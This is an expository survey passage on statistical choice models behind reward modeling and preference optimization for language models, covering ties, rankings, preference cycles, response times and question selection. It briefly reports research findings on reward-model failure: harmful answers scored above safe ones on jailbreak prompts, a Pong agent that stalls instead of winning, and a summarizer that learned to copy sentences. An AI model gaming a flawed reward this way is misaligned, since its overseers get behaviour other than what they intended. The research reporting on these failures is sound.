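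In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns from such mixtures. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and find the information slightly annoying, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, and the few students who badly need it are less likely to hear about it.

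Their main theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Under those conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to each answer's average win rate against all the others. Adding a near-duplicate answer can therefore change how the existing answers rank. Suppose three of five annotators prefer soup to chicken and the other two prefer chicken, so soup wins when these are the only two answers. Now add a clumsier copy of the chicken answer that all five rank just below the original. Soup beats each chicken answer 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. The original chicken answer beats soup 40 percent of the time and its copy every time, so its average is 70 percent. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these labels scores chicken 0.31 above soup, which predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer chicken,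 when 60 percent prefer soup.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point with a five-person example, showing that an irrelevant third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a corresponding requirement, that adding near-copies of existing answers should not change the learned reward function much, and shows that an RLHF estimator fails it. The requirement applies only to representative data. If a dataset leaves out some kinds of answers or annotators, one may want new near-copies to change the scores, since the extra comparisons carry information. Near-copies are common in practice because a language model that writes several answers to one prompt tends to produce clusters of similar ones.

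Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the differences between annotators act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value. But when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as with the Pell Grant, no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover that ranking, even with unlimited data. The researchers add that ranking by average value is also risky, because it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

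Economists model disagreement. They explain some of it with measured characteristics such as income, since cost can matter less to travelers who earn more. For the rest they use the mixed logit, in which each person has her own coefficients, drawn from a distribution the analyst estimates. The predicted share for A is then the average of the individual probabilities. The simplest version is a latent-class model, which has a few groups and a set of coefficients for each. For the example above, it would have two groups, with shares of 60 and 40 percent and gaps of +1 and −5.

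*MixDPO* (2026) brings the mixed logit into DPO. In ordinary DPO, a fixed number sets how strongly a score gap affects choices. *MixDPO* lets that number vary randomly, so ordinary DPO is a special case. The paper cites a theorem by McFadden and Train (2000) that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes. But the theorem allows all the coefficients to vary, while *MixDPO* varies only the strength of preference. If that strength is always positive, people can differ in how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but not in which answer they think is better.

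A mixture also needs several labels from each annotator and a record of who gave them, because when each person supplies one anonymous label, a disagreement looks just like a mistake. Even then, each group's gap is measured in units of that group's own noise, so a gap of 5 may mean that the members care a great deal or just that they read carefully. Economists often convert such gaps into dollars, but annotators' comparisons include no prices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, by contrast, uses the plain logit rather than the mixed one because it studies a single model in a single setting, with no population of choosers who might differ from one another.

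Personalized reward models take a similar approach with more flexible tools. Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a family of methods that learn a small set of shared scoring functions from many annotators' labels. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, with her own short list of weights. The weights correspond to a traveler's coefficients in a mixed logit, and the shared functions correspond to cost and travel time, although the learned functions have no names and may be hard to interpret. Adding a new person requires estimating only her weights, and Freedman reports that as few as ten comparisons have been enough.

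Freedman also preserves the disagreement in the next step. The language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. She chose instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change its result. The demonstration used simulated annotators from three centuries. Three quarters of those from the sixteenth century were "traditionalists", who gave the most weight to authority and purity. Changing the jury or the voting rule could change the winning answer substantially, which supports Freedman's case for choosing the rule openly. No real annotators took part, so we can't tell from the trial whether people would prefer the results.

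Siththaranjan and colleagues did test a remedy on real labels. Their reward model predicts a distribution of values for each answer, with mean μ and spread σ. In one variant, the probability of preferring A to B is the standard normal cumulative distribution evaluated at (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²). They trained the model on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without marking which was which. The share of variation in value that the text could explain fell from 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels to 0.53 on the mixture. This drop shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two kinds of label.

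They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model did so on 25 percent of the prompts. Another variant, which assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced values, did so on 13 percent when they scored each answer by the low end of its range. On harmless prompts, its accuracy in picking the more helpful answer fell from 68 to 66 percent. When they scored answers by the mean instead, the same variant did worse than the ordinary model, at 32 percent, so the gain came from caution about disputed answers. These figures describe only the reward models, because the experiment did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

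### An unknown curve

The formula's logistic curve is also an assumption, and in 1983 the econometrician Stephen Cosslett showed how to estimate a two-option choice model without specifying the curve's shape. Economists call such methods semiparametric because only part of the model has a fixed form.

Kallus carries the idea over to language models. In his setup, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₀ is Φ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), where Φ can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1. As in DPO, the reward gap equals τ times a quantity that two language models can supply:

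**t = log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₀|x) / π₀(y₀|x) )**

Since the curve is unknown anyway, Kallus folds τ into it. He then looks for a model π and a curve that together make the annotators' labels likely. One of his methods sorts the comparisons by their current t, fits the best non-decreasing curve to the labels, adjusts the language model to suit that curve, and repeats. Another estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values of t.

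His third method avoids the curve by comparing pairs of answers with each other. A pair in which y₁ won should tend to have a higher t than a pair in which y₀ won. He writes s for the value of t measured in favor of the chosen answer, and trains on log(1 + e^(−s_i − s_j)) for pairs i and j. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−s_i)), so switching from DPO takes only a small change to the code.

Under his assumptions, Kallus proves that, whatever the curve, the learned policy approaches the best policy within a fixed limit on drift from π₀ as the number of comparisons grows. Labels alone would allow t to be stretched or shrunk unevenly. But gaps between answers must add up, so A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. With at least three sufficiently varied answers, this requirement rules out every distortion except a change of scale, and the limit on drift determines the scale.

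The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the best policy, the comparisons cover the answers that the starting model might write, and training finds the exact optimum of the loss. A laboratory could not easily check these conditions. Kallus points out that his theorem for the third method covers a stepwise objective that engineers can't optimize directly, not the smooth loss he uses in practice.

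The method also assumes that the same curve applies to every pair, which limits what it can repair. In the dinner example, a value gap of 0.2 gave 55 percent against soup and 73 percent against another chicken answer, so no single curve fits both. The assumption also fails when annotators disagree more about some answers than others. An older approach, Manski's maximum-score estimator of 1975, lets the noise vary from pair to pair and requires only that the better option win more than half the time. However, it uses only the direction of each preference, which in general is too little to determine the best policy for anything as flexible as a language model.

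Kallus tested his methods on simulated choices, where he could control the curve. He averaged two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. At s = 1.5, the better answer is chosen only 51 percent of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, and 94 percent of the time when the gap is 2. With an ordinary logistic curve (s = 0), all the methods did well, though the first trailed the others. As s grew, DPO got worse and the first method stayed roughly level. The averaging method did best throughout.

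Kallus repeated the test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with 5,000 prompts. The labels came from a reward model's scores passed through the same curves. DPO's performance again declined as the curve departed from the logistic, and the loss on pairs of pairs was the most stable alternative. Because he did only four runs, Kallus says the results should be read qualitatively. He describes the contribution as mainly theoretical, and nobody yet knows whether real annotators' curves differ enough from the logistic for the method to matter.

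### Is the charge of neglect fair?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a theorem about choices pooled from people with different preferences. The mixed logit was built to model such choices, but they cite nothing by McFadden, Luce or Train. The economics they read was mostly about voting, which led them to the Borda count. Many papers on language-model training cite Bradley and Terry and no other work on choice models.

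Others have connected reward modeling to earlier work on choice. Stanford's textbook credits Thurstone, Luce and McFadden, explains when the independence assumption fails, and describes the red-bus/blue-bus problem and differences among annotators as practical difficulties. Its directions for future work include mixture models that find groups of like-minded people. The 2023 history by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick traces the assumptions behind RLHF to utility theory in economics and philosophy. Zeng and colleagues begin their mathematical account of alignment methods with classical discrete-choice models. Economists have also written about RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) devotes a chapter to it, with sections on what preference data can identify, whose preferences count and how to test choices for consistency.

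Rawat's distinction between two research cultures helps explain the gap. Economists mostly want to infer what drives people's behavior, so a biased coefficient is a failure even if the forecasts look good. Reinforcement-learning researchers want a policy that performs well, so an error in the reward model matters to them only if it makes the trained model worse. The data also differ. Travel surveys record prices, incomes and full lists of options, while preference datasets often hold only a prompt, two answers and a label, which is too little for most of McFadden's tools.

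No published training report for a large model appears to describe a nested logit, a mixed logit or an unknown link. These tools therefore count as dropped by the standard of absence from large-scale training, although "never adopted" would be more accurate. So far they have fit consumer choices better, produced better-behaved reward models, and been tested in small or simulated training runs. These results justify a proper trial, in which a laboratory trains the same large model twice on the same labels, once with the annotators' identities and once without, and asks people who did not supply the labels to compare the results.

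## Which techniques were invented a second time, and were the originals cited?

Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula was a rediscovery of one that Zermelo published in 1929, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Language-model researchers have revisited much of the older work on comparisons. Some gave the results new names, but they usually knew where the ideas came from.

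### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow ties, so an annotator who finds two answers equally good cannot record that judgment. UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4, contains two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both describe her as a choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. Yet the version people use for preference training marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, as Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) show in *TODO*.

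Rao and Kupper published a remedy in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. Write d for the score gap r_A − r_B and α for the judge's threshold. Their model is

**P(A preferred) = σ(d − α), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = whatever is left**

With α = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For any larger α, however, the odds of A against B no longer equal the ratio of their strengths, as Luce's theory of choice requires. Davidson's model of 1970 restores that property. He let the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

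**P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / D, P(tie) = 2ν · e^((r_A + r_B)/2) / D**

Here D is the sum of e^(r_A), e^(r_B) and the tie term, and ν sets how common ties are.

Suppose equal answers tie half the time, which means α = log 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. If A leads B by 1, A wins 48 percent of the time and B wins 11 percent in Rao and Kupper's model, compared with 39 and 14 percent in Davidson's. The rest are ties. The odds of A against B are 4.4 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's model and 2.7 to 1 in Davidson's, the same as in Bradley and Terry's.

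Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's were both used again to rank chatbots. The comparison website Arena used to count a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues fitted the two models to Arena's votes, and with one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the predicted ties were off by more than 10 percent. The researchers then let the parameter vary by pair, calculating it as the sum of a contribution from each chatbot to avoid estimating thousands of separate parameters. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses about as much. They cite both original papers and claim novelty only for the extension.

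Training losses began to account for ties in the autumn of 2024, when three groups published versions within about three months. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added both older models to DPO and kept their original names. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, adopted Rao and Kupper's model and believed they were the first to propose it for human preferences in this setting, although the paper by Chen, Yang and colleagues is dated 27 September and theirs appeared in October. Guo and colleagues introduced a "Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model", whose two formulas are Rao and Kupper's with one Greek letter changed. They cite Rao and Kupper's 1967 paper as their inspiration.

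The earlier example, in which the reward model scores A one point above B, shows how training changes. Under Bradley–Terry, a label for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27. Under Rao and Kupper's model with α = log 3, the same label widens it with a push of 0.52, and a tie label narrows it with a push of 0.37. Ordinary DPO can narrow a gap only when the label favors the lower-scored answer.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also worked out what happens if annotators perceive ties but must pick a side, and do so at random. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those labels learns a reward gap that is too small. With the same threshold, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.15, a gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a gap of 3 becomes 2.54. The shrinkage never exceeds 0.51 for this threshold. Arena's half-win rule has the same effect, because a coin flip also gives each side half a win on average. The answers keep their order,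 and much of the error resembles a change of scale, which a developer would partly correct by tuning τ, without knowing it.

Many developers avoid the problem by discarding ties. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta dropped pairs with similar answers when it trained Llama 3 with DPO, and Alibaba paired only the best and worst of several answers for Qwen2. Rao and Kupper objected in 1967 that a model without ties "is not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class".

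The experiments give the developers some support. Chen and colleagues had a translation model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model, and the same happened in a summarization task. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, the tied pairs did not cause this harm, and they kept the model closer to its starting point. That is a reason to keep ties, though a weaker one than better answers would be. The other two groups report better results than with the ordinary loss. In all three studies, though, automatic scores or other models decided which pairs were tied, and none of the studies tested the losses on judgments from people who had been offered a "tie" button.

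### Ranked lists

An annotator who has read four answers to one prompt can rank them all with little extra effort. The standard model for such data comes from Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975). It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If answers A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 (choosing A first) times 2/3 (choosing B next), or 1/3.

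OpenAI collected rankings of this kind for InstructGPT but split each one into pairs. The ranking A, B, C becomes three labels, with a combined probability of 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.30. If the Plackett–Luce model is right, both methods find the same scores given enough data, but splitting treats one ranking as three independent judgments.

The clearest reinvention in this group is in Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, which calls its method PRO. They began with the Bradley–Terry loss and extended it from one rejected answer to several, borrowing from InfoNCE, a loss that teaches a network to pick out one correct example among many wrong ones. To use the rest of the ranking, they dropped the top answer and repeated the contrast with the next one. The resulting loss for n ranked answers is

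**loss = −Σ log( e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_n)) ), summed over k = 1 to n − 1**

This is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability. Song and colleagues noted the match, called it surprising, and cited Plackett and Luce. They thought it was no coincidence, and they were right, because both derivations repeatedly apply the same choice rule to a shrinking list.

A month before PRO, the DPO paper had deliberately extended its derivation to the Plackett–Luce model, without testing it. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) connected both methods to a loss that search-engine researchers had used since 2008 to train programs that rank documents. *LiPO* proves that all three losses are the same function of a list of scores. However, PRO as published uses different scores, the average log-probability per token, and does not measure them against the starting model.

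Knowing the Plackett–Luce loss's history in search was useful because search researchers had already found better losses. Plackett–Luce uses only the order of the answers, so three answers rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same training signal as three rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Liu, Qin and colleagues adopted a search-engine loss that weights each pair of answers by how much a ranking score would change if the two swapped places. With eight answers per prompt from a small model, this loss beat both versions of DPO on summarization and dialogue.

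Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, reached the same idea from economics and operations research. Their framework turns any suitable model of choice into a loss for training language models, and they credit Thurstone for random utility and McFadden for the multinomial logit. For an annotator who ranks only the top few answers, they extend the logit into a product of successive choices. This is the Plackett–Luce formula for partial rankings, but they attribute it to their own 2023 paper. Their reference list contains no work by Luce, Plackett, or Bradley and Terry, though it includes PRO and *LiPO*, which both cite them. The omission seems to reflect the citation habits of their field more than ignorance of the idea.

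Tang and Feng also ran the comparison that comes closest to measuring how much is lost by splitting rankings into pairs. A reward model picked the best and second-best of five answers to each prompt. They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on these choices with the successive-choice loss, and another with ordinary DPO on the seven pairs that each judgment implies. A GPT model judged the results. Against reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the successive-choice model won 47.7 percent of the time and the DPO model 38.5 percent. The successive-choice model also led by 6 to 12 points on the other three measures.

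That is a large penalty for a method that should, in theory, produce the same scores. Part of the successive-choice model's apparent gain over ordinary DPO on single pairs may come from longer answers. DPO won 40.2 percent against the same references, but after the evaluation corrected for length, it scored 41.2, slightly above the successive-choice model's 40.1. The best results came from another old model, which Mallows proposed in 1957 and Tang and Feng cite. Under its two-answer version, people pick the better answer with a fixed probability, however large the gap between the two. Longer rankings brought no detectable improvement, with win rates of 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1 percent for the top two, top three and top four, and standard errors of about 1.7.

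### Preferences that go in circles

Annotators can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with a 60 percent majority in each case, without anyone being confused. For example, 20 percent might rank the answers A, B, C, another 20 percent B, C, A, and another 20 percent C, A, B, while the remaining 40 percent pick at random. Each majority then consists of two of the ranking groups, or 40 percent of annotators, plus half of those who pick at random.

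*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models (2024)* proposes a more general preference model partly because Bradley–Terry handles cycles badly. In one such cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Training on equal scores doesn't change a language model's behavior, so one that starts out writing A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each will still do so afterward. A model that always wrote C would beat it 57 percent of the time.

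Voting theorists had a solution for groups whose majorities go in circles. Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) proposed choosing by lottery, with the odds set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. Such a choice is a maximal lottery. Researchers on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, arrived at the same object in 2015 as the "von Neumann winner". In symbols, it is a set of probabilities w such that

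**Σ w(a) · P(a beats b) ≥ ½ for every answer b**

where the sum runs over all answers a, and an answer ties with itself at ½. For the cycle above, each answer gets probability one third. Against A, the lottery wins (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3, or exactly half the time, and the same holds against B and C.

In game theory, this is called a Nash equilibrium. Two players each choose an answer, the annotator prefers one of the two, and the equilibrium is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind named their version *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. It replaces the reward model with a network that takes two answers and predicts which one the annotator will prefer, without having to score each one separately. Training then looks for the policy that no other policy beats.

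A 2024 method called Self-Play Preference Optimization finds the equilibrium with a single model. It rewards each answer by the share of the model's own other answers that it beats. Starting from the 80–10–10 mixture, C's reward is 0.57, A's is 0.50 and B's is 0.43, so the model writes C more often. Once C is common, B's reward rises because B beats C. The three shares keep rising and falling in turn, and each averages a third over time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the shares settle, but it also pulls the final mixture toward that model. The result matches a maximal lottery only without the penalty.

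The two approaches can differ widely when a cycle is uneven. Suppose 90 percent prefer A to B and the other two majorities stay at 60 percent. Bradley–Terry puts A 0.42 above C and B 0.42 below it, so with a small τ the model nearly always writes A, although most annotators like C better than A. Under the lottery, it writes C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. Neither outcome is obviously right. The lottery includes B only because B beats C. Randomizing this way protects against an opponent who knows the odds, but a person using a chatbot is just asking a question and may reasonably object to getting B when 90 percent prefer A to it.

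The case for the lottery is stronger when there is no cycle. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier dinner example, adding a clumsier copy of the chicken answer changed Bradley–Terry's choice from soup to chicken. The lottery chooses soup with or without the copy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* makes a similar argument for the approach and shows that Nash learning approximates the old voting rule.

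The original work is mostly cited. The self-play paper credits social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, for its solution. The DPO paper also mentions the von Neumann winner, but sets it aside because dueling bandits receive labels as they learn, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. It is harder to say whether preference cycles are common enough to be worth handling, since most preference datasets contain one pair per prompt and a cycle needs at least three answers.

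### Learning a policy without a reward function

Years before DPO, some preference-based reinforcement learning systems worked without a reward model. Wilson and colleagues published the best-known example in 2012. As Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) describe the approach in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the program keeps a probability distribution over possible policies. It draws two policies, runs both from the same starting state, and asks a person which run was better. It then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of policies that would make the answer likely.

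The older method resembles DPO in its likelihood. In both, the probability of a person's judgment depends directly on the policy, but the formulas differ completely. In the older method, a judgment is likely under a policy if the preferred run is close to what that policy would have done, measured as the straight-line distance between states. This makes sense for a robot arm, whose position can be described by a few numbers, but Abdelkareem and colleagues note that it restricts the method to low-dimensional, continuous states. Written answers have no comparable distance between them, and DPO instead uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model.

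Another early family of methods compared policies directly by running several, asking people to choose between their runs, and ranking the policies by those choices. These methods needed no distance measure, but every new policy required new judgments, whereas DPO reuses the same dataset throughout training. Abdelkareem and colleagues explain that learning a policy directly can use data very inefficiently, which is why other researchers turned to estimating a reward-like function first.

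In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues write that preference-based reinforcement learning methods generally estimate a reward first and then optimize it. This fairly describes most of the field, but they don't mention the exceptions. DPO isn't a reinvention of those exceptions, because its formulas and procedures differ from theirs.

### Response times

A person who takes ten seconds to choose between two pictures probably cares less about the difference than one who chooses at once. Psychologists formalized this in the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff developed in the 1970s for memory experiments. The chooser accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a limit in favor of A or B. The greater the difference in value, the faster the evidence drifts toward one side. If v is the speed of the drift and a the distance from the starting point to each limit, with the noise scaled to 1, the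 simplest version gives

**P(A chosen) = σ(2av), average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)**

The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with a score gap of 2av. The second adds the average decision time. When a is 1, an even choice takes 1 unit of time on average. People choose A 95 percent of the time with a gap of 3 and 99 percent of the time with a gap of 5. Telling these gaps apart from choices alone takes many repetitions, but the average times, 0.60 and 0.39, differ by about a third.

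Two recent papers apply the diffusion model to reward learning. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices with response times to find a person's favorite option in fewer questions, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops losses for training reward models on choices and response times. Both papers name the diffusion model and its origin in psychology, so they borrow it openly. Both also find, as the arithmetic suggests, that response times help most when preferences are strong.

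Response times are harder to interpret for written answers than for pictures. An annotator may spend a minute reading two long replies and a second deciding, so the recorded time mostly reflects length and reading speed. Unless a laboratory subtracted the reading time, its reward model would learn that people have stronger preferences between short answers than between long ones. No published training report for a large model appears to use response times.

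### Which were reinventions, and what did the delay cost?

| Older work | Newer use | Same mathematics? | Original credited? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties: Rao and Kupper, Davidson | DPO losses with ties | Yes | Yes | Inherited, once under a new name |
| Ranked lists: Luce, Plackett | PRO | Yes, in the loss | Yes, after the derivation | Reinvented |
| Ranked lists: Luce, Plackett | Tang and Feng's top-choice loss | Yes | No, but credits McFadden and Thurstone | Inherited through economics |
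| Maximal lotteries | Self-play and Nash learning | Yes, without the drift penalty | Self-play paper credits social choice | Inherited |
| Policies learned without rewards | DPO | No | Discusses the field as a whole | Loose resemblance |
| Diffusion model of response time | Reward learning from times | Yes | Yes | Inherited |

Only PRO meets the test for reinvention, and its inventors noticed the match with earlier work before anyone else pointed it out. Once DPO existed, reinvention hardly delayed the use of ranked lists, because the DPO paper already contained the Plackett–Luce version. Information was lost earlier, when OpenAI split its rankings into pairs in 2022. Tang and Feng measured a gap of 6 to 12 points, which is the best available estimate of what splitting loses. But they used one small model, with a reward model in place of annotators, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to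 InstructGPT.

Methods for handling ties took longer to arrive, appearing more than a year after DPO and five years after human comparisons were first used on language models. The delay did little measurable harm, since dropping tied pairs works well for ordinary DPO and the bias from forced choices doesn't change the order of answers. Developers mainly lost the money they had paid for judgments they discarded. Three research groups also spent the same few months deriving nearly the same loss function.

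There is no before-and-after comparison on a large model for the other cases. Recent recipes use generative reward models and rubrics, which can express a near-tie without Rao and Kupper's threshold. Judged by published large-scale training, every technique in the table except DPO itself counts as dropped, or at least not yet adopted.

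## Why do laboratories collect comparisons in bulk instead of choosing each question?

Annotators working on a chatbot compare whatever pairs of answers they are given. Developers usually produce these pairs by drawing prompts from a list and sampling answers from a model, without calculating how much they would learn from each comparison. A decision analyst, who wanted to ask as few questions as possible, would find this wasteful. Around the year 2000, computer scientists wrote programs that chose each question.

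### The most valuable question

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. The standard advice was to test every woman over 35, although the best choice depends on how each woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Describing her preferences fully would require a number for each of the model's 108 outcomes. An interviewer usually finds each number with a standard gamble, asking whether she would rather have the outcome for certain or take a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until her answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome.

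The program of Chajewska and colleagues begins instead with a probability distribution over the woman's utilities, which it estimates from other women's answers. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility under that distribution. For each question it might ask, it then works out how much the answer would improve the plan on average. This quantity is the value of information:

**value of a question = Σ P(answer) · (expected utility of the best plan after that answer) − (expected utility of the best plan now)**

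The program selects the question with the highest value, updates the distribution with the answer and repeats. It stops once the expected loss from acting on the current distribution falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient must choose between two treatments, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The first leaves her with a stiff knee, which she has already valued at 0.7. The second means daily medication for life, and other patients' answers suggest that she could value this anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, all equally likely. The average is 0.65, so her doctor should recommend the first treatment.

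Suppose the doctor considers asking whether life on medication is worth more than 0.7 to the patient. There is a 40 percent chance that she says yes. If she does, medication is worth 0.8 on average, and the doctor switches treatments. Otherwise the recommendation stays the same and is worth 0.7. The expected result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74, so the question is worth 0.04. Asking whether the value exceeds 0.5 is worth nothing, because even a yes would only raise medication's average to 0.7, the same as the current recommendation. Asking about 0.65 splits the possibilities evenly and so gives the most statistical information, but it is worth slightly less, 0.0375. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best threshold always lies where two plans are equally good, as they are here at 0.7.

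They tested the program on utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and tried the program on the rest. With a loose stopping rule, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. A stricter rule took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss from at most 0.04 to at most 0.015. The questions also tended to be easy, because most were far from the point where the woman would be indifferent. But because the answers came from recorded utilities, the test could not show how the program handles someone who contradicts herself.

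Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, assigned a penalty to each question and allowed for wrong answers. He also showed that judging questions one at a time can work very badly. In his example, six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighboring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but which two is unknown. Each of six risky decisions leads to either of two neighboring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh decision is safe and worth 0.75.

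Suppose the program asks about outcome 6 and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible, so the best gamble is worth (0.95 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.725, which is less than the 0.75 from the safe choice. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the program asks nothing. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95, with a penalty of only 0.02 per question.

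Boutilier's remedy was to plan whole sequences of questions in advance. With four outcomes, the main part of this calculation took 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. With 20 outcomes, each step took about eight times as long. The program could only approximate the value of each question, so it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### From one patient to many annotators

Both programs question one person to make one decision for her from a fixed list of outcomes. A chatbot's developers collect judgments from many annotators, most of whom will never see the conversations their judgments affect. Annotators want different things, so there is no single set of utilities to estimate. The possible outcomes are all the texts the model could write in reply to any prompt.

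The calculation also becomes unmanageable. To find the exact value of one comparison, developers would have to train the reward model twice, once for each possible label, then train the language model against each version and measure which gave better answers. Choosing one question from 1,000 candidates would take 2,000 reward models and 2,000 language models. A practical method needs an approximation that takes less compute, usually a measure of how uncertain the reward model's predictions are. But the predictions can be very uncertain for two answers that the language model would never write, and a label for those answers would be nearly worthless.

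### How the questions stopped being chosen

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a stand-in of this kind for Atari games and simulated robots. They trained three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the labels. For each question they needed, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips, and they sent people the pairs for which the predictors' estimates differed most. A pair was a good candidate if the predictors put the left clip's chance of being preferred at 90, 50 and 10 percent, and a poor one if all three put it at 50 percent, because those estimates did not differ.

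Christiano and colleagues then tested this method by replacing the chosen questions with random ones. They used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game, and averaged the results over several runs. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. The simulated annotator always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the worse results. Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" and left the value of information to future work. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* still listed the choice of queries as an important research challenge and connected it to the older work on preference elicitation.

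In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human judgments at the start of training. The agent later reached situations that the predictor had never learned to score. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on forever. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

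They also saw little left to gain from using fewer labels. A day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A selection method that halved the number of labels would have saved $18.

OpenAI researchers then applied the approach to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), training a version of GPT-2 on up to 60,000 human judgments. Labelers compared new answers during training, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. But the researchers sampled the prompts and answers at random and no longer chose which questions to ask.

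Collecting comparisons during training helped with summaries. The model trained this way beat one trained on the same number of labels collected beforehand in 64 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit.) Continuous collection made no real difference in simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone.

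Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided to stop collecting comparisons during training. Data collection, reward modeling and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole system. Quality control suffered too, because by the time the labeling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. On Reddit posts, a labeler and a researcher picked the same summary out of four only 38 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for two researchers and 25 percent for random guessing. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which the researchers failed to notice in time. They suspected that labelers rewarded copying because it is quick to check for.

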